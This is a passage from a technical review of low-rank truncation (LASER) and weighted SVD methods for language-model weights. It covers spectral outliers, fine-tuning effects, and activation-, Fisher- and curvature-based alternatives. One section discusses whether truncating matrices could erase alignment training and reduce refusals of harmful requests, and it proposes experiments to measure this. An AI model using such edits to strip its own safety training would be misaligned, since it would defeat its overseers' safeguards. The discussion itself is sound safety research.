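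Chen and colleagues suggest that truncation helps on GSM8K by removing spurious next-word associations. Their explanation also fits the shrinking benefit, because several worked math examples could make generic continuations less likely. But neither explanation accounts for the losses with four and eight examples unless truncation also removes something useful. Perhaps truncation always does some damage, which shows only when the examples already provide what truncation would have added.

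The "Madrid" prompt is a simpler case, since Pythia-1B answers "Spain" without truncation when the prompt ends in "the country of". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that better prompting can remove the need for LASER here, though it makes the input longer and requires more computation. The longer prompt still ends in a word that "the" often follows, so it probably works by making clear that a country should come next. Its success also shows that the model can retrieve the country with the components LASER would delete still in place.

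Testing one prompt isn't enough to show how much of LASER's gain on CounterFact could be achieved by better wording. To find out, one could rewrite every prompt to specify the kind of answer, then measure GPT-J's accuracy with and without truncation. If the gap nearly closed, format would explain most of the gain.

### Higher accuracy with worse probabilities

Sharma and colleagues found higher accuracy but worse log-loss in six combinations, all of them on tasks with a fixed set of labels. Log-loss improved in all nine combinations with open-ended answers.

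With fixed labels, accuracy depends only on how the model ranks the labels, so it can rise while the model gives every label less probability. These invented probabilities for a woman's biography show how this could happen on Bios Gender:

| | "female" | "male" | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before truncation | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.950 |
| After truncation | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.980 |

The answer changes from wrong to right, but the loss on this question rises from 3.91 to 4.14. GPT-J's average loss on the task also rises, from 3.86 to 4.20.

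This is a problem for the simplest version of the format view. If truncation had adapted GPT-J to the style of Bios Gender, the model should have given more probability to the two permitted words. After truncation, it gave less to the correct word on average, and since it ranked that word first on 97.5% of questions, the incorrect word usually had even less. Truncation improved GPT-J's choice between the two words without making it more likely to use them.

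A fixed bias could produce this result. GPT-J might score "male" too high for every biography and so misclassify many women. A truncation that removed the bias would correct these errors without improving the model's understanding of any particular biography. This would still fit the model to the task, but to its labels rather than its style. A simple check would be to leave the weights unchanged and add a constant to one label's score, choosing the constant on the same validation questions. If this also brought GPT-J close to 97.5%, there would be no reason to attribute the gain to knowledge or to the particular components that LASER deleted.

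On the open-ended tasks, loss can improve without the correct answer becoming more likely relative to wrong answers of the same kind. On CounterFact, truncation raised the typical probability that GPT-J gave the correct answer by a factor of about 2.1. Suppose that generic words held 52% of the probability on every question, and that truncation redistributed all of it among the other words in proportion to their existing probabilities. Every other word's probability would then rise by a factor of about 2.1, and the loss would improve by the observed amount, but "Dutch" would be no more likely relative to "French" than before.

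The figure of 52% is plausible, since "the" and "a" together had 57% of the probability in Pythia-1B's response to the "Madrid" prompt, although the redistribution there favoured "Spain". One control for CounterFact would be to block a short list of generic words from GPT-J's answers and compare its accuracy with LASER's 24.0%.

### Whether the answer was already in the model

A change of format could explain why rare facts gain the most, though this finding seems to favour the idea that truncation uncovers weakly learned knowledge. Suppose a model is asked about a common fact and a rare one. It gives "the" a probability of 0.30 on both questions, and gives the correct answer 0.40 on the common fact and 0.20 on the rare one. If truncation reduces "the" to 0.05 on both and no other word overtakes the correct answers, the model now gets both questions right. Only the answer about the rare fact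 is newly correct, although truncation lowered the probability of "the" equally on both questions.

Truncation also made GPT-J more consistent across paraphrases. This is good evidence that truncation did not just fit the model to one wording, since that should have made its answers to other wordings worse. Truncation could still have fitted the model to the type of answer, because every paraphrase of a CounterFact question has the same name as its answer. The validation set also contained paraphrases, so the search favoured truncations that worked for many wordings.

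The most important objection is that a change of format can't supply a missing fact. If truncation makes GPT-J answer "Dutch" for Paul Citroen, either something in the model already linked him to Dutch or the model guessed. Guessing probably accounts for part of the gain on CounterFact, because a model that names some language will be right more often than one that answers "the". One could estimate that part by answering every question with the most common answer for its relation and counting how many of the newly correct answers this reproduces. Any gain beyond that must come from information about the individual subjects.

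On open-ended factual questions, the format view is largely compatible with the claim that truncation makes hidden knowledge accessible, because it explains what kept the model from giving an answer that its weights already contained. The two views conflict more on tasks with fixed labels, where a change in the balance between two labels can raise accuracy without any hidden knowledge. The truncated matrix doesn't need to store the answer in either case.

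## The view that small singular values carry needed information

Staats and colleagues found cases in which deleting the smallest singular values does more damage than deleting larger ones. If truncation instead removes noise, common next-word associations or an unsuitable answer format, the model can do without the components with the smallest singular values, at least for the task at hand. The study, first posted in October 2024 and presented at NeurIPS 2025, covers the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and BERT, which fills in masked words as RoBERTa does.

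### Outliers at both ends of the spectrum

Staats and colleagues compared each matrix's singular values with the Marchenko–Pastur law for random matrices and looked for outliers, which are values outside the law's interval. They fitted the law to the variance of each trained matrix's entries because regularisation (pressure towards small weights during training) has strongly affected some of Llama's matrices.

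In block 20 of Pythia, saved checkpoints show strong outliers appearing among the largest singular values of the value matrix late in training, while the attention-output matrix stayed close to the law. Block 2 had fewer and smaller outliers, which the researchers attribute to weaker gradients in early layers.

Researchers had seen large outliers before, but several feed-forward matrices unexpectedly had singular values below the law's lower edge.

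### Comparing singular vectors with the layer's inputs

An outlier suggests that training changed the matrix, but not what the change has to do with text. Staats and colleagues therefore compared each input direction $v_k$ with the inputs that actually reach the layer. They ran text through the model, recorded the input vector $x$ at every token position, and computed the covariance matrix

$$F = \text{average of } (x - \bar{x})(x - \bar{x})^\top,$$

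where $\bar{x}$ is the mean input. The eigenvectors $f_j$ of this matrix are perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary without being correlated, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance along one of them. The overlap of component $k$ with the data is its best match among these directions:

$$O_k = \max_j |v_k \cdot f_j|$$

The paper omits the absolute value, but the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. The overlap is 1 if $v_k$ coincides with an eigenvector. An overlap of 0.5 means that one eigenvector accounts for a quarter of $v_k$'s squared length. A randomly oriented $v_k$ would have an overlap of about 0.12 in BERT's 768 dimensions and about 0.06 in Llama's 4,096. In the feed-forward input matrix of BERT's block 10, the overlap exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and fell considerably in between.

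The table shows which end of the spectrum had high overlap in block 10 of the other two models.

| Matrix | Pythia-410M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Large | Large |
| Key and value | Large | Large and small |
| Attention output | Neither | Neither |
| Feed-forward input | Large and small | Large and small |
| Feed-forward gate | (no such matrix) | Large and small |
| Feed-forward output | Large and small | Very little |

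Staats and colleagues suspect that Llama's gate makes some weights in the feed-forward output matrix redundant. That can't be the whole explanation, because in block 5 they report overlap at the small singular values for every Llama matrix except the attention-output one. Pythia also varies from block to block, and in block 15 its feed-forward output matrix had no overlap at the small singular values.

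The measure counts a match with any eigenvector equally, even one along which the inputs barely vary. High overlap therefore shows that training has aligned the matrix with the data, but not that the components with small singular values receive strong inputs.

The overlaps also developed at different times. In block 10 of Pythia, the leading components of every matrix had begun to align with the data by step 1,000 of training, but the smallest components of the feed-forward matrices aligned much later. This is some evidence against the idea that trailing components contain common next-word associations, because Chen and colleagues found that Pythia models learn to predict "the" within about ten steps. The evidence isn't conclusive, because block 10 is in the middle of the network while LASER helps mostly in late layers, and because an association could move between components during training.

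### Deleting one tenth at a time

To find out which components the model relies on, Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They tested each group in each type of matrix separately, setting that group's singular values to zero in every block and measuring the increase in perplexity on BookCorpus, a collection of books.

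Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values greatly increased perplexity for every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, deleting smaller singular values did less damage, as expected if larger ones always matter more. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall. In the feed-forward matrices, however, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting tenths from the middle. The size of a singular value is therefore an unreliable guide to its importance in these matrices, although the largest tenth still matters most.

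Pythia had not been fine-tuned before this test, so small singular values can matter in a model that has only been pretrained. The result is compatible with LASER's gains, because LASER also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting general text while making it more accurate on factual questions.

LASER also deletes many large singular values. When it keeps 40 of the 4,096 components in a GPT-J matrix, it removes about nine tenths of the largest tenth. Staats and colleagues found that tenth to be the most important when they removed it from every block of Pythia. But GPT-J can answer more questions correctly after losing most of it from one late matrix, so the number of matrices altered may matter more than the size of the deleted singular values.

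### Why a small singular value can matter

Staats and colleagues' explanation is based partly on the shape of the matrix. In a random square matrix, the lower edge of the Marchenko–Pastur interval is zero, so the matrix maps many input directions almost to zero before training starts. Training strengthens a few of these and leaves most of the rest negligible. In a feed-forward matrix, which is not square, no singular value starts near zero. Training can then reduce some singular values relative to the others, so a small singular value can be the result of learning.

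This explains how a small value could be meaningful, but not why deleting it should do more harm than deleting a larger one. Stronger inputs can explain the greater harm, as in the "Madrid" example with two components. If $v_k$ coincides with an eigenvector of variance $\lambda$, the component contributes variance $\sigma_k^2\lambda$ to the layer's output, so a trailing component can outweigh a middle one if its $\lambda$ is large enough. The final version of Staats and colleagues' study adds a linear random-matrix model to explain how the vectors of small singular values can carry more information than those of larger ones.

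The shape argument correctly predicts a difference between the two newer models. Llama's key and value matrices are not square and have outliers at the small end, while Pythia's are square and do not. But the matrices with small-end overlap in Llama's block 5 seem to include the query matrix, which is square, so a rectangular shape may not be necessary.

A model can also depend on a component that contains nothing learned. In an appendix, Staats and colleagues trained two small networks to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. In one network, they froze the first two layers at their random starting values and trained only the rest. The fully trained network reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one 46%. They then deleted singular values from the first two layers of each network until they had removed 80% of the total. The fully trained network still scored 50%, but the partly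 frozen one did no better than random guessing.

The frozen matrices contained no information from the photographs, yet the later layers had learned to use their outputs. An increase in perplexity therefore doesn't prove that the deleted components held learned information. The result also weakens the case for Berlyand and colleagues' rule of deleting singular values that look random, because a network can depend on those values.

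### Before and after fine-tuning

Staats and colleagues' strongest claim is that fine-tuning makes small singular values important. They tested it with BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. In one version, they deleted a tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings and then fine-tuned the model. In the other, they fine-tuned the model first and then deleted the same tenth.

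Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values did serious damage whether it was done before or after fine-tuning, and doing it after reduced accuracy almost to random guessing. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning left final accuracy within the error bars from five training runs, but deleting it afterward reduced accuracy sharply. In the final version of the study, Staats and colleagues report that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential after fine-tuning.

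Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022) had found something similar in *Language Model Compression with Weighted Low-Rank Factorization*. They fine-tuned BERT on STS-B, a test of judging how similar two sentences are in meaning, and then measured its performance with a different tenth of the singular values deleted from every layer each time. Deleting the smallest tenth lowered performance as much as deleting the second-largest tenth. They therefore proposed a decomposition that accounts for how much each weight matters to the task.

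Both experiments show that small singular values matter in a fine-tuned model. They don't show that fine-tuning made them matter, because the order of steps in the BoolQ experiment also affects whether the model can recover. Fine-tuning can repair the damage from removing components only if they are removed first.

Hsu and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on several language tasks and then kept only 33% of the ranks in its transformer blocks. Its average score on seven of the tasks fell from 84.1 to 42.9. Another round of fine-tuning raised the score to 80.1, recovering about 90% of the loss. If training can repair most of the damage from so large a truncation, it could presumably repair the damage from removing the smallest tenth of the components, whether or not they were important beforehand.

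A better test would be to fine-tune the model, then restore only its trailing components to their state before fine-tuning. If accuracy fell, the changes to those components must have mattered. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports a similar test on models that had supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then reinforcement learning. Restoring the original singular values had a negligible effect on performance after either stage. The singular values had changed by at most 0.005, and the changes were not concentrated among the largest or the smallest.

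This counts against the idea that fine-tuning works by strengthening or weakening small singular values. It leaves open whether fine-tuning changes their directions. Suppose that fine-tuning adds a small piece $\varepsilon\, u_i v_j^\top$ to the matrix, where $i$ and $j$ are different components. To first order, the change in each singular value is

$$\Delta\sigma_k = u_k^\top(\varepsilon\, u_i v_j^\top)\,v_k = \varepsilon\,(u_k \cdot u_i)(v_j \cdot v_k) = 0,$$

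because $k$ cannot equal both $i$ and $j$. The singular vectors rotate, so the matrix responds differently to its inputs, but restoring the singular values would not undo the rotation.

Other experiments suggest that the importance of small singular values depends on the matrix, the task and the length of training. *LoRA-XS* (2024) reports a test on a fine-tuned RoBERTa model that kept only the largest, middle or smallest singular values of selected matrices. Keeping the largest generally worked best, and keeping the middle or smallest usually caused a sharp drop in performance. The exception was the feed-forward input matrix, where keeping the smallest worked better than keeping the largest on a paraphrase task and a movie-review sentiment task. This fits the finding that the small singular values of feed-forward matrices carry something important. A personal project, *Task Dependent Importance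 of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, found that the smallest singular values in DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, are critical early in fine-tuning but matter less after longer training. If that holds more generally, the result of a single before-and-after comparison could depend on when training stops.

### The proposed reconciliation with LASER

Staats and colleagues use the BoolQ result to explain why earlier researchers disagreed. Hsu's group fine-tuned BERT before deleting components and found that small singular values were essential, while Sharma's group did no additional fine-tuning and found that deleting them could help. On this account, small singular values become important mainly during fine-tuning, so deleting them is safe before fine-tuning but not after.

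However, the two groups' experiments differ in more than fine-tuning. Hsu's group deleted components from every layer at once, as Staats and colleagues did, while LASER truncates one matrix or a few. Their deletions therefore also affected the early feed-forward layers, where truncation harmed GPT-J even without fine-tuning.

LASER also reports the truncation that gave the best accuracy on the task out of hundreds tried, so it could find one that helped even if most did harm. Staats's and Hsu's groups deleted each tenth of the singular values in turn and reported every result.

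One could separate these explanations by truncating both a base model and its fine-tuned version, once in a single late matrix and once in all of them. If fine-tuning matters, the fine-tuned version should degrade much more than the base model in both cases. If the number of matrices matters, both versions should still work well after the single truncation but degrade after the larger one.

Chen and colleagues ran the single-matrix half of this comparison for a different purpose. They applied LASER to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K math problems. When both versions had the same number of worked examples in the prompt, the effect of truncation on them always differed by less than one percentage point. If instruction tuning had made the trailing components much more important for math, truncation should have hurt the tuned version noticeably more. This is evidence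 against the reconciliation as a general rule, but the test covers only one skill, and a LASER search could select a matrix that instruction tuning had barely changed.

### Whether truncation could erase alignment training

Staats and colleagues extend their argument to alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful behaviour. They cite earlier evidence that alignment can make a model worse at some tasks, and suggest that deleting small singular values might improve its scores by undoing some of that training. If so, truncating a model after alignment could unintentionally make it less safe.

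They did not test this. They fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions, and the Pythia and Llama models they studied were base models. The suggestion also can't explain LASER's main results, because GPT-J, the model that gained most, had no alignment training to undo. The abstract of the February 2025 version includes a warning that truncation "may compromise model alignment", but there is no mention of alignment in the abstract of the final version.

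Later researchers have nevertheless cited the idea as a finding. According to *SMoA* (2026), Staats and colleagues showed that removing small singular values can increase perplexity, "especially after alignment or downstream fine-tuning". But Staats and colleagues measured perplexity on a model that had not been aligned or fine-tuned, and in their fine-tuning experiment they measured accuracy instead.

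*Shortcuts in the Tail* provides some evidence about other things that models learn in fine-tuning. It examines the change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix, $\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$, in three instruction-tuned models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Truncating $\Delta W$ lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on four classification tasks. It also made the models rely less on shortcuts, which are features that often accompany the right label in the training data without being the reason for it. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the gap in performance that shortcuts cause between groups of examples shrank by a factor of up to five. Most of what the models needed from fine-tuning was therefore in the leading components of $\Delta W$.

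The largest components of the fine-tuning update $\Delta W$ could still be among the smallest components of the full fine-tuned matrix. For example, if fine-tuning raises the strength of a component from 0.5 to 0.6, the increase of 0.1 may be the largest part of $\Delta W$. Truncating $\Delta W$ would then keep the increase, but truncating the full matrix could delete the whole component if 0.6 is still small compared with the other singular values. The concern about alignment therefore remains plausible even though models can tolerate truncation of $\Delta W$.

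*Decomposed Trust* (2025) studies the effect on alignment more directly by comparing base and chat versions of Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, after several levels of low-rank compression. The tests cover privacy, fairness, ethics and resistance to adversarial inputs. But because the compression applies to the whole model, the results can't show whether truncating one matrix would have the same effects.

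No published study seems to have applied LASER to an aligned model and then measured how often it refuses harmful requests. The GSM8K results don't show this, since a model could keep its math ability while losing its tendency to refuse. A useful experiment would truncate the same late matrix in a base model and its aligned version, and measure both refusals and accuracy. It would also need to delete an equal number of middle components for comparison, because a drop in refusals after truncation might only mean that deleting any components disrupts refusal.

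## Whether singular vectors are the right pieces to remove

All four views describe what a matrix's trailing components contain, so they depend on singular components being meaningful pieces of the matrix. But a matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, and the SVD is only one of them. It is computed from the weights alone, without regard to the inputs that reach the layer or how the layer's outputs affect the loss.

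GPT-J normalises the residual stream before a feed-forward layer, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds an offset. If someone doubles the gain and offset of one coordinate and halves every weight that multiplies that coordinate, the model computes exactly what it did before. But the layer's input matrix now has different singular values and singular vectors, so truncation would delete something different. A unit of the model's function shouldn't depend on how the same computation is divided between the gains, offsets and weights.

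### Weighting by the layer's inputs

Activation-weighted SVD looks for the low-rank matrix that best preserves a layer's outputs, not its weights. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SVD-LLM*, do this in five steps:

1. Run sample text through the model and collect the layer's input vectors as the columns of a matrix $X$.
2. Compute $XX^\top$ and find a matrix $S$ such that $SS^\top = XX^\top$. (A standard method, Cholesky factorisation, gives one.)
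3. Apply the SVD to $WS$ instead of $W$.
4. Keep the $r$ largest singular values, which gives a truncated matrix $(WS)_r$.
5. Multiply by $S^{-1}$ to get the compressed matrix, $\hat W = (WS)_r S^{-1}$.

The error in the layer's outputs is then

$$\|WX - \hat WX\|_F = \|(W-\hat W)S\,S^{-1}X\|_F = \|WS-(WS)_r\|_F = \sqrt{\sigma_{r+1}^2 + \sigma_{r+2}^2 + \dots}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $WS$. The factor $S^{-1}X$ drops out because $(S^{-1}X)(S^{-1}X)^\top = I$. Its rows are perpendicular and have length one, so multiplying by it leaves the Frobenius norm unchanged. Deleting one component causes an output error exactly equal to its singular value, and by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem no other matrix of the same rank does better.

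The weighting can reverse the order of importance. Take the earlier matrix $W = 3\,u_1v_1^\top + 1\,u_2v_2^\top$ and suppose that the sample contains two inputs, $0.5\,v_1$ and $2\,v_2$:

| Component | Singular value of $W$ | Size of its input | Singular value of $WS$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1v_1^\top$ | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $u_2v_2^\top$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Plain truncation to rank one deletes the second component and gives an output error of 2, while weighted truncation deletes the first and gives an error of 1.5.

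Correlated inputs change the components themselves. If nearly every input is a multiple of $v_1 + v_2$, the output is nearly always a multiple of $3u_1 + u_2$, and a single component can reproduce it. Someone who studied only the weight matrix's singular vectors would describe two functions, although the layer has only one on these inputs.

The weighted version also gives the same answer after the change of gain described above, because $WS$ has the same singular values as the layer's outputs, $WX$, and the change doesn't alter those outputs.

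An earlier method, ASVD, rescales each input coordinate by its average size but ignores correlations between coordinates. Wang and colleagues give an example in which deleting an ASVD component with a singular value of 0.1 causes an error of 1.1, while deleting one with a singular value of 0.9 causes an error of 0.7.

They compared the methods by removing 20% of the parameters from LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023. For a square matrix, this means keeping only 40% of the maximum rank. The table shows the resulting perplexity on WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) and C4 (web pages).

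| Method | WikiText-2 | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 5.68 | 7.34 |
| Plain SVD | 20,061 | 18,800 |
| Fisher-weighted SVD | 1,727 | 1,511 |
| ASVD | 11.14 | 15.93 |
| Activation-weighted SVD | 7.94 | 15.84 |

Plain SVD made the model unusable, but activation-weighted SVD did not. However, the sample text for the weighting came from WikiText-2, and the weighted method's advantage over ASVD almost disappeared on C4, so the best components seem to depend on the text used to find them. Plain SVD also did much less damage to larger models. WikiText-2 perplexity was 54 for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA and 11.3 for the 65-billion-parameter one.

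Researchers have since applied weighted decompositions to newer models than those in the LASER experiments. Sundrani, Tudisco and Minervini (2025) tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B in *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection*, and Xv, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested two Qwen3 models in *ARA*. Both groups aimed to compress the whole model rather than to find a truncation that raises accuracy.

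Xv and colleagues also show a limit of activation weighting. When they reduced Llama 2 7B to 80% of its size with the same proportional cut to every matrix, its perplexity rose from 5.47 to 8.38. When they instead used training to set the cut for each matrix, leaving some whole, it rose only to 6.42. Output errors of the same size evidently matter more in some layers than in others, which activation weighting doesn't measure.

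### Weighting by the effect on the loss

Fisher-weighted SVD, the method that Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2022, takes the loss into account. It estimates the importance of each weight by its Fisher information $I_{ij}$, the average squared gradient of the task's loss with respect to that weight. Ideally, the low-rank matrix $\hat W$ would then minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} I_{ij}\,(W_{ij}-\hat W_{ij})^2.$$

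This problem generally has no closed-form solution, so Hsu and colleagues give equal importance to all weights that multiply the same input coordinate. For each coordinate, they add up the Fisher information of those weights and put the square root of the total on the diagonal of a matrix $D$. They then decompose $WD$, truncate it and multiply by $D^{-1}$, as in activation weighting but with $D$ in place of $S$.

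For a single token, the gradient for weight $W_{ij}$ is $g_i x_j$, where $x_j$ is the input and $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the layer's $i$-th output. Summed over all outputs, the squared gradients for input $j$ equal $x_j^2\|g\|^2$. Like ASVD, the method gives more weight to coordinates with large inputs, but it also gives more weight to tokens where the layer's output strongly affects the loss.

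Hsu and colleagues attribute the importance of small singular values to the fact that plain SVD treats all errors in the weights alike. If trailing components make up most of a weight that the task depends on, truncation will distort that weight. To test this, they repeated their sentence-similarity experiment on BERT with both decompositions. The table shows how much performance dropped when each group of singular values was deleted, for five of the ten groups.

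| Group deleted | Plain SVD | Fisher-weighted SVD |
|---|---|---|
| Largest tenth | 25.4% | 24.1% |
| Second | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Fifth | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Ninth | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Smallest tenth | 4.9% | 0.2% |

The model is the same in both columns, but only plain SVD puts something important in the smallest tenth. The Fisher-weighted version showed no jump in damage at the smallest tenth on any of the eight language tasks. The finding that small singular values carry needed information therefore partly reflects how plain SVD sorts that information. The Fisher ranking uses gradients from the task's own training data, so it isn't surprising that it matched the task better, but the difference still shows that the importance of the smallest tenth is not a fixed feature of the model.

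With plain SVD, the sentence-similarity model did better when it kept 20% of the ranks than when it kept 30%, which resembles LASER's gains. With Fisher weighting, this irregularity disappeared and performance rose steadily with rank. Both the 20% and 30% models are heavily compressed, and neither is compared here with the intact model, but the result shows that deleting more can help simply because plain SVD orders the components badly for the task.

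Later methods no longer assign the same importance to every weight attached to an input. *Numerical Optimizations for Weighted Low-rank Estimation on Language Model* (2022) gives each weight its own importance and finds the low-rank matrix by numerical optimisation. It reports better results than Fisher-weighted SVD, but the method takes about 1.5 more GPU hours for each BERT task. When each weight has its own importance, the best rank-10 solution need not contain the best rank-9 solution, so there may be no ordered list of components to interpret. *Generalized Fisher-Weighted SVD* (2025) instead transforms both sides of the matrix before decomposing it, which accounts for correlations among the inputs and among the output gradients.

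### Decomposing blocks of rows separately

Sreeram and colleagues question another assumption of plain SVD, that one set of directions suits the whole matrix. They suggest that a matrix's rows fall into several groups, perhaps because some handle syntax and others meaning, and that each group overfits in its own way. Truncating the whole matrix at once would then leave noise in some groups and delete useful structure from others.

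Finding the best groups is too slow to be practical, so the method cuts the matrix into 2, 4, 8 or 16 blocks of consecutive rows. It applies the SVD to each block, keeps the $j$ largest singular values and stacks the results. With $K$ blocks, the new matrix can have a rank of up to $Kj$, compared with $j$ for an ordinary truncation.

In a full search, using blocks gave GPT-J higher accuracy than LASER did on all eight tasks. The gain on Epistemic Reasoning was large but probably reflects a change of label. The other gains ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 points and averaged 0.6. RoBERTa gained 6.0 points on WikidataQA and 2.6 on Bios Profession, but at most 0.4 on any other task. The search had five times as many candidates as LASER's, including all of LASER's, so small gains would not be surprising even if the groups were arbitrary.

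There is little reason to think consecutive rows form meaningful groups. Each row of a feed-forward input matrix corresponds to one of the layer's hidden units, and reordering those units, with the output matrix rearranged to match, would not change what the model computes.

On RoBERTa, Sreeram and colleagues also tested groups fitted to the rows, using an algorithm that alternates between assigning each row to its nearest subspace and refitting the subspaces. Adding these groups to the search made no difference on seven tasks and raised accuracy on FEVER from 52.7% to 53.5%. If different groups of rows overfitted in different ways, the fitted groups should do noticeably better than arbitrary blocks.

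### Removing directions of low curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) offers the most informative alternative to singular vectors for questions about function. It uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values in some direction. The researchers reasoned that mechanisms used on many kinds of text should have high curvature on average. A direction that matters for only one memorised passage may have high curvature for that passage, but almost none when averaged over a large body of text.

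To estimate the curvature, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the inputs $a$ to each feed-forward matrix and the gradients $g$ at its output. They then computed

$$A = \text{average of } aa^\top, \qquad G = \text{average of } gg^\top.$$

Apart from its scale, $A$ is the matrix $XX^\top$ of activation-weighted SVD. Let $v_j$ be the eigenvectors of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ those of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The weight matrix is then a sum over all pairs:

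$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j.$$

Under the K-FAC approximation, the curvature along $u_i v_j^\top$ is $\lambda_i\mu_j$, so moving the weights a distance $t$ in that direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda_i\mu_j t^2$. Merullo and colleagues keep the highest-curvature pairs that together account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and delete the rest. The edited matrix can still have full rank.

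Plain SVD ranks components by their strength in the weights, without using the data, while the curvature edit ranks them by $\lambda_i\mu_j$, regardless of their strength, $C_{ij}$. Neither ranking matches the estimated increase in loss from deleting a component, $\tfrac12\lambda_i\mu_j C_{ij}^2$.

They applied the edit to layers 23 to 25 of OLMo 2 7B, an openly released model with public training data, and kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three feed-forward matrices. Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it could continue 3.4% of them, while its perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The effect on other abilities varied widely:

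| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| OpenBookQA, with the relevant fact in the prompt | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| TriviaQA, with a source article in the prompt | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| PopQA (facts), from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 |

Performance mostly held up on logical reasoning and on questions with the answer in the prompt, but fell on factual recall and arithmetic. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model set out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The tasks didn't divide perfectly, since accuracy on a test of following directions also fell, from 70.8% to 62.4%.

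The rise in perplexity alone does not explain these losses. Merullo and colleagues also tested BalancedSubnet, a method that suppresses chosen passages by learning which individual weights to remove. It raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.6, but the model still scored 76.6% on TriviaQA from memory and 61.0% on GSM8K.

Among the facts, accuracy fell most on relations that are rare in training text. It barely changed for the largest city of a country, but fell by 78% of its original value for the chief executive of a company. The ordering by frequency is approximate and comes from an earlier OLMo model. LASER had the opposite effect on GPT-J, where accuracy improved most on the rarest facts. The experiments don't contradict each other, since they differ in model, layers and goal. But they show that removing the less important part of a late feed-forward layer does not always improve recall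 of rare facts, because the result depends on how one defines "less important".

### Where the decompositions agree

In OLMo 2 7B, plain SVD suppressed memorised text about as well as the curvature edit. After Merullo and colleagues truncated the feed-forward matrices of layer 21, the model could continue 3.0% of the memorised passages, with a perplexity of 22.5. On a separate set of memorised historical quotations, plain SVD left 17.5% intact, compared with 16.1% for the curvature edit. The curvature edit did better in a smaller language model and in an image classifier.

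The two methods gave similar results but divide the matrix differently. At layer 22, inputs from memorised text were 23% stronger than those from ordinary text along the lower-curvature half of the directions, while ordinary text was 26% stronger along the top tenth, and the difference shifted steadily across the groups in between. The singular vectors showed no such order, and in the last layer their top tenth responded more strongly to memorised text. Merullo and colleagues also found two samples of odd text, of a kind that can include missing function words, after the SVD edit and none after the curvature edit. Two samples are very little evidence, but they would fit the view that plain truncation suppresses words such as "the". They report no scores for recall, arithmetic or logic after the SVD edit, so it is unknown whether plain truncation would separate those abilities in the same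 way.

Even well-chosen components do not act independently. Safari and Hutter (2026), in *SVD-Surgeon*, start from activation-weighted SVD and adjust the singular values that remain after truncation to make up for those they deleted. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the singular values, the best adjustment is

$$\delta\sigma_{\text{kept}} = H_{\text{kept,kept}}^{-1}\,H_{\text{kept,deleted}}\,\sigma_{\text{deleted}}.$$

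If the kept and deleted components affected the loss independently, $H_{\text{kept,deleted}}$ would be zero and no adjustment would help. In OPT-6.7B, a Meta model from 2022, the adjustment lowered perplexity from 21.2 to 17.0 with half the parameters removed, and from 945 to 47 with 70% removed. Choosing which components to delete by their estimated effect on the loss, instead of by size, made little further difference. The harm from deleting a component therefore depends on the strength of the others, so it does not measure what that component does by itself.

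These results support conclusions about layers more than conclusions about singular components. Altering late feed-forward layers also produces gains with other methods. Sreeram and colleagues got them with arbitrary blocks, and Sharma and colleagues got one by deleting small individual weights. But the order of importance among the components does not hold under other methods, and neither does the finding that the tail is important in BERT. A claim that a particular trailing component stores the prediction of "the" after "of" would therefore need to be tested with another decomposition.

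An obvious check on LASER is to repeat its search on GPT-J with $WS$ in place of $W$. In the two-component "Madrid" example, the component for "the" contributed slightly more to the output than the one for "Spain". If typical inputs had the same strengths as in that example and were uncorrelated, activation-weighted truncation would keep "the" and delete "Spain". If GPT-J lost LASER's gains under this truncation, that would suggest the gains depend on plain SVD's failure to preserve the layer's usual outputs.

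## Which abilities low-rank compression damages first

If particular components store one ability, deleting them should damage that ability much more than others. Compressing a whole model with SVD deletes components from most of its matrices, so the order in which abilities decline might show what those components stored. Researchers who develop compression methods rarely examine this order, because they mainly want to show that a new method beats older ones. *AA-SVD* (2026) and *LACE-SVD* (2026), for example, measure perplexity and accuracy on six or seven multiple-choice tests, mostly about common sense.

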